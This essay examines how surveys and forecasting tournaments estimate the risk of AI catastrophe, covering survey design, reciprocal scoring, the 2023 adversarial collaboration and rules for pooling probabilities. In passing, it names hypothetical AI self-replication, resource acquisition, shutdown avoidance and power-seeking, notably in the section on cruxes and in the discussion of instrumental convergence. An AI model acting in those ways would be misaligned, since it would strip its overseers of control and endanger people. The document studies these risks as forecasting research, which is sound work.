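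This is compatible with a median of 5%, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which she already sees. AI Impacts' respondents themselves ranked false information first among 11 worrying scenarios, and 86% said it deserved substantial or extreme concern. People answer an open question with what comes to mind first, so they might never mention a risk that a probability question would make them consider. Grace also notes that the London survey had a response rate of 4%, which leaves even more room for selection bias.

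AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace still described its results as "coming soon". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% said the same of faster progress. Opinion may well have moved towards caution since then, but the two results don't show by how much, because the 2023 question asked which speed would make people most optimistic and did not offer stopping as an option.

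A preference for slowing down can't be converted into a probability either. One researcher may think a 2% chance of catastrophe justifies a halt. Another may put the chance at 20% and oppose a halt because she expects less careful developers to carry on.

### Very small probabilities

Respondents who answer in whole percentages can't express a probability between 0% and 1%. Someone who believes the probability is 0.01% must answer 0%, which rules the event out, or 1%, which overstates it a hundredfold. Grace argues that this rounding can't explain her survey's results, because someone with a tiny probability in mind would write 0% or 1% and would be unlikely to write 5%. Rounding could distort results more where typical answers are below 1%, as with the LEAP experts' 0.3% for a catastrophe by 2030.

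Answers in the middle of the scale have a different problem. Some people say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they have no idea, and a survey records this as a 50% chance. If 90 people out of 100 answer 5% and the other ten write 50% because they don't know, the median stays at 5% but the mean rises to 9.5%. A "don't know" option would catch many of these answers, as would a follow-up question to everyone who writes 50%.

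The largest effect appeared when the Forecasting Research Institute changed the format of the answer in a survey of college graduates without special expertise. One group first saw the odds of some familiar rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their own probabilities in the form "1 in X". Grace and colleagues report that this group's estimates of the existential risk from AI were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those given in the usual format. A drop of six full orders of magnitude would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

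The test changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so it doesn't show which mattered more. It also doesn't show which estimates were better. The lightning example shows people what a small probability looks like, but it may also pull their answers towards the numbers they have just read. A percentage box similarly pulls answers towards numbers between 1 and 100.

Grace doubts that the result undermines her survey, because she knows of only one such test and AI researchers have more practice with numbers than the general public. She also argues that those who have thought longest about AI risk would have come across comparisons with other rare events, so if such comparisons corrected people's estimates, theirs should be lower. In her survey, their estimates were similar or somewhat higher. People who find a risk alarming are more likely to keep thinking about it, however, which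 weakens this last argument. Still, the test is a strong reason to disregard the public's estimates of extinction but only a moderate reason to doubt the researchers'.

### Vote shares reported as probabilities

In LEAP's first wave, forecasters answered a question about the speed of AI progress by predicting the result of a vote rather than giving a probability. The question described three scenarios for 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and independently develops new cures for cancer. In the slow one, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. The moderate scenario lies in between. No objective measurement can establish which scenario fits the world best, so forecasters predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each one in December 2030.

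The average expert predicted that 23% would choose the rapid scenario and 28% the slow one. When the Forecasting Research Institute announced the results in November 2025, it described the 23% as the chance experts gave the rapid scenario.

A predicted share of votes is a different quantity, much as a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that she has a 55% chance of winning. Let p be a forecaster's probability that progress turns out to be rapid. Let a be the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" if it did, and b the share who would choose it even if it didn't. The share she should expect on average is p × a + (1 − p) × b. Three forecasters with very different beliefs can all arrive at 23%:

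| Probability that progress is rapid (p) | Votes for "rapid" if it is (a) | Votes for "rapid" if it isn't (b) | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | any | 23% | 23% |
| 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 40% | 50% | 5% | 23% |

The forecaster in the top row is certain that progress will not be rapid, but she expects some easily impressed panelists to vote for "rapid" anyway. The forecaster in the middle row expects the panel to be unanimous whatever happens, and the expected share equals the probability only in this special case. Even then, she might reasonably answer 0%, because she thinks the most likely result is that nobody votes for "rapid". The forecaster in the bottom row considers rapid progress fairly likely but expects the panel to disagree about whether it has happened.

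The announcement also blurred the difference between a scenario that comes true and one that is merely the closest match. If AI has sped up research enormously by 2030 but cured no cancers, panelists could still choose the rapid scenario as the closest of the three.

Readers pointed out both problems within weeks, and the institute corrected its report and announcement. The new text says that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will say that the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. This describes the answers accurately, but it doesn't give the probability of rapid progress, which a forecaster needs to combine separate risk estimates for rapid and slower progress. Suppose she puts the chance of a catastrophe at 8% if progress is rapid and 1% if it isn't. If she mistakes the 23% vote share for the probability of rapid progress, her overall estimate is 2.6%. The beliefs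 in the top and bottom rows of the table produce the same vote share but would give her 1% and 3.8%.

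## What happens when experts and forecasters debate the risk

Unlike most surveys, the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had participants challenge one another's views. They had four months to read each other's reasons, argue and revise their forecasts, and the organizers paid for accuracy and for persuasion. Experts' and superforecasters' forecasts about AI converged very little, and a smaller, more intensive project in 2023 had much the same result. This suggests that the two groups didn't disagree only because each knew something the other didn't.

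### The four stages

The tournament had 169 participants. Williams, who co-wrote one of the Forecasting Research Institute's summaries, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The experts came from several fields, including nuclear war and biological threats, and only about 30 answered as AI specialists. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, explains how it worked in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

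Participants first made forecasts without seeing anyone else's. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. Next, the organizers merged the teams to combine superforecasters with experts, and asked for another revision. In the final stage, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could update once more. Participants explained their forecasts at every stage, writing more than five million words in total. Everyone forecast the main existential risks, and each person also received a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions, on topics such as spending on the largest AI training run.

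For questions with answers due by 2030, the organizers set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, calculated with a proper scoring rule. To reward persuasion, they also paid the participants whose comments and explanations were voted most helpful by their teammates. Neither method works for extinction by 2100, since few people will work harder today for a small payment in 2100. They therefore used a method called reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions.

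### Scoring a forecast that no one can check yet

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed splitting accurate forecasters into two groups and paying each person more the closer she comes to predicting the other group's median. Forecasters can learn their scores on a question about 2100 within days, because scoring requires only the other group's answers.

The method depends on forecasters expecting one another to do serious work. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie must each say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. They could all say zero without any effort, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after careful modeling. Once they all settle on one of these answers, nobody gains by switching alone, so they can win without doing careful work. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always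 does the careful modeling, and that anyone who does it arrives at the same answer, they can win only by doing it too. This is why the method calls for forecasters with strong records and a reputation to protect.

The second condition is doubtful for AI risk, because people who have studied the question at length reach very different answers. A forecaster who believes the risk is 10% but expects the other group's median to be 1% should answer 1%. If her penalty is the squared distance from that median, she expects a penalty of (0.10 − 0.01)² = 0.0081 for answering 10% and none for answering 1%. She also has a reason to ignore evidence that the other group hasn't seen. To address this, Karger and colleagues propose using large groups that share information freely. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding some fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5%.

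Participants in the tournament stated their own beliefs separately, without reward, and then earned a reciprocal score by predicting what the superforecasters and the experts would say. The published figures for AI risk are mostly the unrewarded beliefs, so participants could give unusual views without hurting their chances of winning money, but they weren't directly rewarded for accuracy.

The best evidence for reciprocal scoring comes from questions that resolved quickly. In an experiment with 1,500 members of the public, a third gave their forecasts without rewards for accuracy, a third earned rewards under a proper scoring rule, and a third earned rewards for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two rewarded groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the first group. Superforecasters had a good record on short-run questions, so their answers were a sensible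 target. They have no such record on extinction, and a participant who correctly predicts a mistaken consensus still earns a full score. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) therefore calls such scores a silver standard and recommends treating them warily.

### What the two groups forecast

Hadshar reports these medians for AI. A catastrophe means that more than 10% of people die within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 remain.

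| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' probability of a catastrophe by 2030 is 35 times the superforecasters', but their probability by 2100 is less than six times the superforecasters'. For extinction, the ratio falls from 200 to about eight. The gap for a catastrophe grows in percentage points, however, from about a third of a point to almost ten. The ratio matters to someone who multiplies the probability by the number of lives at stake, and the levels matter to someone who wants to keep the risk below a fixed limit, such as 5%.

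Dividing each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure gives a rough estimate of how likely the group thought an AI catastrophe would be to cause extinction. By 2100, this is about 18% for superforecasters and 25% for experts. The groups therefore disagreed mainly about whether a catastrophe would happen, and much less about whether one would cause extinction.

Experts and superforecasters were also fairly close on how capable AI would become. Experts expected advanced AI, which the tournament defined by a long list of abilities, in 2046, and superforecasters expected it in 2060. They differed much more about its effects. Experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. A superforecaster could expect very capable AI within decades and still think institutions would absorb it gradually.

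Superforecasters still cared about the risk from AI, even though they gave it a low probability. They considered nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but when the organizers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share.

### Who predicted the others best

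Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of the risk. Among the top fifth of AI experts on this measure, the median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was 3%, a quarter of the median for all AI experts. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, it was 1.82%. If people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at predicting the future, the lower estimates deserve more weight.

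The evidence for this is limited, partly because the top fifth of the experts was only five people. Superforecasters scored better than experts overall, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a small community and have often discussed forecasts with one another, so they may simply know how their friends think. The score also penalizes people with unusual views who assume that others share them, even when those views are correct.

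*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. Their own forecasts were extreme for the distant future but not for the near future. The paper suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when the result is unlikely to embarrass them.

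A belief in accelerating progress would produce the same pattern. If a quantity starts at 1, adding 1 each year and doubling each year both give 2 after one year. After ten years, the first gives 11 and the second gives 1,024. Two people who expect these different kinds of growth can therefore agree about next year and disagree enormously about the next decade, without either reasoning badly. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris something similar, that an exponential curve is very hard to tell from a flat line near its start.

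### How little the tournament changed minds

Both groups lowered their estimates of the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and the experts lowered theirs more. The experts' median fell from 6% at the start to 3% at the end, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap narrowed from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times.

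Dropout, rather than persuasion, may explain some of this movement. According to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the more worried experts had left sooner, the median would have fallen without anyone changing their mind. Karger doubts that dropout distorted the final figures much, because those who stayed barely changed their forecasts and those who left probably wouldn't have either. But he acknowledges that it makes changes between the first and last stages hard to interpret.

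The debate also varied in quality. In some exchanges Karger read, one person pointed out a fact and another revised a forecast because of it. In others, an expert cited the risk estimates in the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, a superforecaster replied that these were just one philosopher's opinion, and the discussion ended there. Participants debated in written comments on an online platform. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning, and he knew most of his teammates only by anonymous usernames. This format could fail to produce agreement even if the arguments were good enough.

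### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The institute tested this possibility in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents learn to state each other's views fairly and look together for evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which recruited 11 skeptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had given extinction from AI a probability below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of them.

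Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read, forecast and argued online. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other side, and both had to summarize the other's position. The skeptics could also question specialists from organizations including the AI company DeepMind.

Their main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after the AI model GPT-4 was released that spring. Only one cited something like a new argument,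 which was a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. The debate itself therefore probably changed forecasts even less than the medians suggest.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result well. At the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and each group mostly described the other's arguments as the other would have. The concerned group knew that the skeptics considered it very hard to kill everyone and distrusted theories without real examples. The skeptics knew that the concerned group considered alignment an unsolved problem and expected competition to make AI companies careless. Summarizing an argument is a modest test of understanding, and deeper understanding might take longer than eight weeks, but these participants had far more time and help than survey respondents get.

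The choice of participants limits how far the result applies to other people. The skeptics had already spent months in a tournament full of arguments about AI and still held low estimates, so they were probably harder to persuade than someone new to the subject. Both groups came from the ends of the range of estimates, and people in between might have changed their estimates more.

### Looking for a question that would settle it

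The two sides also searched for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates for 2100. Together with the researchers, they came up with about 250 ideas and made quick forecasts on 33 of them. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find an AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would shrink the gap between their estimates by only 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

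A confident skeptic cannot coherently expect her estimate to change much. Her probability today must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one. If she had a 20% chance of reaching 1% by 2030, her probability today would have to be at least 0.2 × 1% = 0.2%. If her probability today is 0.1%, she can give herself at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%. She may still react strongly to an event she considers unlikely. According to Karger, the skeptics gave the evaluator's finding a chance of about 1%, but said it would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%.

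The two groups mostly wanted to know different things. The concerned group's most important questions were about alignment research, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. Neither side would have learned much from near-term economic effects, which people often discuss in this debate. Participants expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because a trusted peer's change of mind would signal new evidence, but they can't rule out social pressure.

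These results apply to one question at a time. The researchers didn't ask how people would respond if ten alarming things happened together, because the number of combinations was too large. Several surprises in the same direction could move a skeptic much further than the answer to any single question.

### A disagreement partly about speed

The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause human extinction, the loss of half the population, or a severe drop in how people rate their own lives. The skeptics therefore did not think AI was safe, and one of them wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

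Both groups also thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. The skeptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant answered 2045 and the median skeptic 2450, the Forecasting Research Institute reports. Some skeptics expected a long tail of tasks that would still need people, and thought an AI would need physical abilities as well as mental ones to do great harm.

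The groups' agreement over a thousand years seems to come from both the longer period and the question's inclusion of milder outcomes. For existential catastrophe before 2100, their final medians differed by a factor of almost 170. For a less extreme event, AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the skeptics' median was 1% and the concerned group's was 32%, a factor of 32. The factor was only 1.3 for the question that covered a thousand years and a still broader set of outcomes. Only that last question counted poor well-being, so the two effects can't be separated exactly from these figures.

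If the skeptics' 30% came from a constant yearly risk, the risk before 2100 would be about 2.7%, because 1 − 0.7^(77/1000) ≈ 0.027. The concerned group put most of its 40% before 2100. The tournament's follow-up survey showed a similar effect when it asked about the same event with two deadlines. Assuming that AI able to replace human labor arrives by 2070, superforecasters gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 and experts gave 6%. For extinction by 2200, the figures were 3% and 7%, so the ratio of the experts' estimate to the superforecasters' fell from six to a little over two.

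The timing of the risk affects what to do about it. If the danger builds up over centuries, people will probably have time to notice and correct mistakes, and gradual safety research may be enough. If most of it falls within the next few decades, they may have to act before they understand the technology. Two people who both accept a long-run risk of 30% to 40% can therefore reasonably disagree about emergency measures. However, a forecast for the year 3000 is much less reliable than one for 2030, and many participants on both sides stressed how little they trusted their own long-range numbers.

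### Explaining the gap

Expertise is the most obvious explanation for the disagreement. AI specialists know more about the technology, and some readers of the tournament's results suspected that superforecasters had never properly encountered the arguments for concern. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, is consistent with that suspicion. Only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as protecting themselves. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such concepts.

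Familiarity could cause concern, but concern could just as well lead people to read about AI safety and learn its vocabulary. The adversarial collaboration is better evidence because it followed the same people over time. After a median of 80 hours of work, the skeptics could explain instrumental convergence, and their median estimate of the risk had risen by 0.02 percentage points. This shows that informed people can remain unconvinced, though it doesn't prove that learning has no effect on anyone, since the researchers had picked the skeptics for their low estimates.

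Results so far also haven't shown which group to trust. Superforecasters and experts performed about equally well overall on the 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

Selection affected both groups. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, which may have pushed the experts' estimates up. But Karger suspects that some of the most worried experts stayed away because they were too busy working on the danger. At least three superforecasters declined because they thought the risks were negligible, and their absence would, if anything, have raised the superforecasters' median. The experts' 3% for extinction doesn't look inflated next to AI Impacts' much larger and less selective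 survey, where the median was 5% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Selection probably explains much of who joined the concerned side in 2023, but less of the gap in the tournament.

General pessimism is another possible explanation, because participants who gave high risks for AI also tended to give high risks for nuclear war and pandemics. Nuclear experts put extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at about 0.5%, roughly seven times the superforecasters' 0.07%. That is close to the ratio for AI, so at least part of the gap may have little to do with AI itself. However, experts and superforecasters agreed almost exactly on extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, at about 0.004%. Forecasters can base that estimate on how often such events appear in the geological record. The groups disagreed on dangers with no comparable historical record, for which they had to choose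 a starting estimate.

In the adversarial collaboration, the skeptics tended to start from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived on most continents. Both are appeals to precedent, and the evidence doesn't settle which one advanced AI resembles more. The skeptics can point to a long record of predicted disasters that never happened, but the concerned group can reply that experience with ordinary technologies may be a poor guide to one that can outthink its makers.

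The starting point also determines which outcome seems to need a long chain of events. Several skeptics argued that many separate things would have to go wrong before humanity died out. If there are ten such steps and each has a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the risk is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. One of the concerned group's arguments was that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. If survival requires two safeguards, each with a 90% chance of working, the risk is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. These inputs are invented but unremarkable, and the results are close to the skeptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20%. When the project ended, the concerned group could restate the skeptics' argument, but the skeptics' list of the best opposing points did not include the argument about survival.

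## Combining many answers into one number

The 2023 adversarial collaboration ended with medians of 0.12% for the skeptics and 20% for the concerned group. Averaging these gives about 10%, while another standard rule, the geometric mean of odds, gives 1.7%. The sixfold difference comes entirely from the choice of rule, not from any added evidence about AI.

### Three rules

Suppose five forecasters put the probability of the same catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%.

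- The median is the middle answer when the answers are in order, here 5%. With an even number of answers, it is halfway between the middle two.
- The arithmetic mean is (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)/n. Here the answers add up to 66.1%, and a fifth of that is 13.2%.
- The geometric mean of odds starts by turning each probability into odds, o = p/(1 − p). The pooled odds are O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and the pooled probability is O/(1 + O). The five odds are 1 to 999, 1 to 99, 1 to 19, 1 to 9 and 1 to 1. Multiplying 999 × 99 × 19 × 9 × 1 gives about 16.9 million, whose fifth root is 27.9. Odds of 1 to 27.9 are a probability of 3.5%.

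Converting the answers to odds before taking their geometric mean ensures that the combined probabilities of catastrophe and no catastrophe add up to 100%. The geometric means of the raw probabilities are 3.0% for catastrophe and 84.2% for no catastrophe, which add up to only 87%.

The rules react very differently when the most optimistic forecaster becomes more confident:

| Rule | Lowest answer is 0.1% | Lowest answer is 0.0001% | Lowest answer is 0% |
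|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Arithmetic mean | 13.2% | 13.2% | 13.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.5% | 0.9% | 0% |

### When each rule is right

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when various rules for combining answers give the correct probability. Averaging is correct when each answer describes a different case and exactly one of the cases applies. Suppose a claim about "Cambridge" has a 30% chance of being true if it refers to the English city and an 80% chance if it refers to the one in Massachusetts. If both readings are equally likely, the chance that the claim is true is 55%.

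Averaging estimates of AI risk amounts to believing that one forecaster has the right view of the world and that nobody knows which. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and can't tell whom to trust. The mean of the two probabilities is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 3.2%.

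The mean is also the natural choice for calculating an expected loss. If the catastrophe would kill 800 million people and each of the five forecasters is equally likely to be right, the expected number of deaths is 13.2% of 800 million, or about 106 million. The geometric mean would give 28 million, or only 7 million if the lowest answer fell to 0.0001%. It would be strange to drop most precautions against a danger that one forecaster puts at 50% because another changed their answer from "very unlikely" to "extremely unlikely".

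But the mean depends heavily on the highest answers. The forecaster who said 50% contributes 10 of the mean's 13.2 percentage points. If she only meant that she had no idea, most of the mean comes from an answer that wasn't an estimate.

The geometric mean gives very low answers more weight than the arithmetic mean does. Going from 0.1% to 0.0001% divides the odds by about a thousand, as does going from 50% to 0.1%, so by Bayes' rule both steps require equally strong evidence. If the forecaster has that evidence, the pooled number should reflect it, but the arithmetic mean barely changes. If she is merely overconfident, the geometric mean carries her error into the result. Tammet and colleagues' analysis includes a correction for sources that exaggerate their log-odds (the logarithms of the odds) by a known factor, but nobody knows the factor for AI catastrophe. For example, a forecaster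 who habitually doubles her log-odds and reports 0.0001% should have said 0.1%.

On ordinary questions, the geometric mean of odds has been slightly more accurate than the median or the mean. Across 847 resolved yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, with recent forecasts weighted more heavily, its average Brier score was 0.116, compared with 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the mean. It is therefore a reasonable default for someone who wants the most accurate forecast. However, those forecasts ranged only from 1% to 99%, so the result helps little in deciding how to treat an answer of 0.0001%.

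The median requires no theory of where the answers came from. It describes a typical view, and a typing error or a protest answer can barely move it, so surveys and tournaments have good reason to report it. But when a question has several possible outcomes, their medians may not add up to 100%. If three people divide 100% among three outcomes as 60/30/10, 30/10/60 and 10/60/30, the median for each outcome is 30%, for a total of 90%. Means always add up to 100%, which makes them safer for models that combine several outcomes.

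### Answers of exactly zero

A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, even if a thousand other people answer 50%. An answer of 100% has the opposite effect, and if one person answers 0% and another 100%, the rule gives no result at all. Analysts therefore replace or remove such answers first, and the method they choose can determine the outcome. If the most optimistic of the five forecasters had answered 0%, the geometric mean could be any of these:

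| Treatment of the zero | Pooled probability |
|---|---|
| Replace it with one in a billion | 0.2% |
| Replace it with one in a million | 0.9% |
| Replace it with the next-lowest answer, 1% | 5.4% |
| Leave it out | 8.1% |

Someone who answers 0% probably means "too small to bother with". Leaving the answer out discards a real opinion, but replacing it with one in a billion gives it a precision the respondent never expressed. The best remedy is to ask respondents for a number above zero.

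In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff pooled historical base rates instead of people's answers, replacing each zero with the next-lowest value. The rates included how often newly arrived intelligent species drove others extinct, how often products had serious defects, and how likely other proposed causes of human extinction were. For human extinction in the first 50 years of superhuman AI, the arithmetic mean was 3.75% and the geometric mean was 0.03%. The arithmetic mean seems more appropriate here, because the base rates reflect competing views of what AI most resembles. The 3.75% still depends on which comparisons Freitas-Groff included and on weights chosen by judgment.

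### Extremizing

Many forecasting teams extremize the pooled forecast, or push it further from 50%. One way is to raise the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. With a power of 1.5, the five forecasters' pooled odds fall from 1:27.9 to about 1:147, which lowers the probability from 3.5% to 0.7%.

The justification for extremizing is that each forecaster knows only part of what the group knows. If several people each arrive at 60% for different reasons, someone who knew all of the reasons could be much more confident. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) traces the effect to the base rate that the forecasters share. Each forecast combines this base rate with private information, so averaging counts the base rate several times. The paper therefore defines extremizing as a move away from the base rate. In Phoenix, where it rains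 on about 10% of days, a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% one, although it is closer to 50%.

This distinction matters a lot for rare events. Suppose two forecasters both start from a 1% risk of catastrophe, and each finds separate evidence that raises her estimate to 5%. Each piece of evidence has multiplied the odds by about 5.2, from 1:99 to 1:19. Someone who has both pieces should multiply by 5.2 twice, which gives a probability of 21.5%. Pushing the pooled 5% away from 50% lowers it instead. Squaring the odds, for example, gives 1:361, or 0.3%.

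The case for extremizing weakens as forecasters share more information:

| What the two forecasters' evidence has in common | Correct combined probability |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.5% |
| Half of it, measured in log-odds | 10.7% |
| All of it | 5% |

*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) concludes that some extremizing is almost certainly needed in practice, but less when forecasters' information overlaps. Lichtendahl and colleagues find that when forecasters share information, it can even be right to move the pooled forecast back towards the base rate. The forecasts alone don't show how much information the forecasters share, so *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (2025) proposes asking them extra questions.

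Forecasts of AI catastrophe are poor candidates for extremizing. Participants in the 2022 tournament spent months reading one another's arguments. AIRO's four models come from two companies and probably learned from much of the same text. Forecasters also disagree about the base rate, so it isn't clear which direction counts as more extreme. Extremizing isn't reliable on ordinary questions either. On the Metaculus questions, raising the odds to the power of 2.5 improved the Brier score from 0.116 to 0.115 but worsened the logarithmic score from 0.370 to 0.386. Lower is better for both scores, and the logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes more severely.

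### Weighting by performance

The choice of whom to count can matter more than the choice of formula. The mean would be 0.55% if only the two most optimistic of the five forecasters were counted, and 30% if only the two most worried were. Counting everyone equally is also a choice, and in the 2022 tournament it would give the 88 superforecasters three times the combined influence of the 29 AI experts who estimated the probability of extinction.

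The best-known method for choosing weights is the classical model, which Roger Cooke and colleagues first proposed in 1988. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) describes how it works. Experts answer the questions of interest, along with test questions from their own field whose true answers the analysts know or will soon learn. For each question, experts give a median and a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

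Analysts score her on statistical accuracy and information. Statistical accuracy measures how compatible her ranges are with what happened. With ten questions, she should expect about one true value to fall outside her ranges. If three do, her statistical accuracy is 0.07, because a perfectly calibrated expert would do that badly or worse 7% of the time. Four misses give 0.01, and five give 0.002. Her information score is higher when her ranges are narrower. Analysts multiply the two scores, leave out experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cut-off, and average the remaining experts' forecasts, weighted by their scores.

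In a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, nine specialists answered 13 test questions, and their statistical accuracy ranged from 0.45 to about one in a billion. Only two received any weight in the combined forecast, which scored 0.928 for accuracy, while an equal-weight combination of all nine scored 0.044. Colson and Cooke report that in 33 applications between 2006 and 2015, fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. Reputation can't replace testing, because experts' ratings of one another tend to match years of experience and publication records, but not performance.

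For AI catastrophe, the obstacle is finding test questions similar enough to the question of interest that accuracy on them suggests accuracy on it. Questions about benchmark scores, spending on computing and counts of AI incidents can be answered within a year or two. But a forecaster can predict these well and still be wrong about whether an AI system would try to take power, or whether people could stop it. Colson and Cooke warn that decision-makers will reject the weights if they don't accept the test questions as a fair indicator.

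Analysts would also need many questions to establish whether an expert is calibrated. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports that Bolger and Rowe consider ten too few and calculate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments.

Adding questions helps less if their answers are correlated. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) estimates that the 18 to 21 test questions in three social science studies carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. In Calleo's model, if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of questions carries more information than about 15 independent ones.

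AI questions are especially prone to this problem, because faster progress than expected would raise benchmark scores, revenue and spending together. A well-calibrated forecaster who was surprised once by the pace of progress could be wrong about all three and lose her weight in the combined estimate. In Calleo's simulations, the usual test rejected up to 68% of calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. A forecaster could just as easily look skilled on 20 questions because she guessed the pace correctly.

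### What a median hides

The individual answers from the 2022 tournament varied far more than the group medians. For human extinction from AI by 2100, the superforecasters' highest answer was about 100 billion times their lowest nonzero answer, and some answered exactly zero. Apart from two outliers, the AI experts' answers ranged from about one in a thousand to near certainty. The experts' median was only eight times the superforecasters', so knowing someone's group revealed fairly little about their answer.

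Experts disagreed more, in relative terms, about nearer deadlines. The AI experts' answers for extinction by 2030 spanned roughly ten orders of magnitude, so the highest was about ten billion times the lowest. Fifteen specialists in general existential risk mostly stayed within one or two orders of magnitude of each other for 2100, but they also disagreed widely about 2030.

These ratios overstate the practical disagreement. One in a million and one in a trillion differ by a factor of a million but by less than 0.0001 percentage points, and few decisions would depend on which is right. There is also little reason to think anyone can tell such probabilities apart. Estimates of 0.1% and 50% differ by a factor of only 500, but a government might leave a 0.1% risk to specialists, while a 50% risk would justify emergency measures.

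A median can't show whether a group is divided in this way. The five forecasters' median would still be 5% if all of them had answered 5%. Publishing the range of the middle half of the answers, or the share above some threshold such as 10%, would reveal the difference and take almost no extra work.

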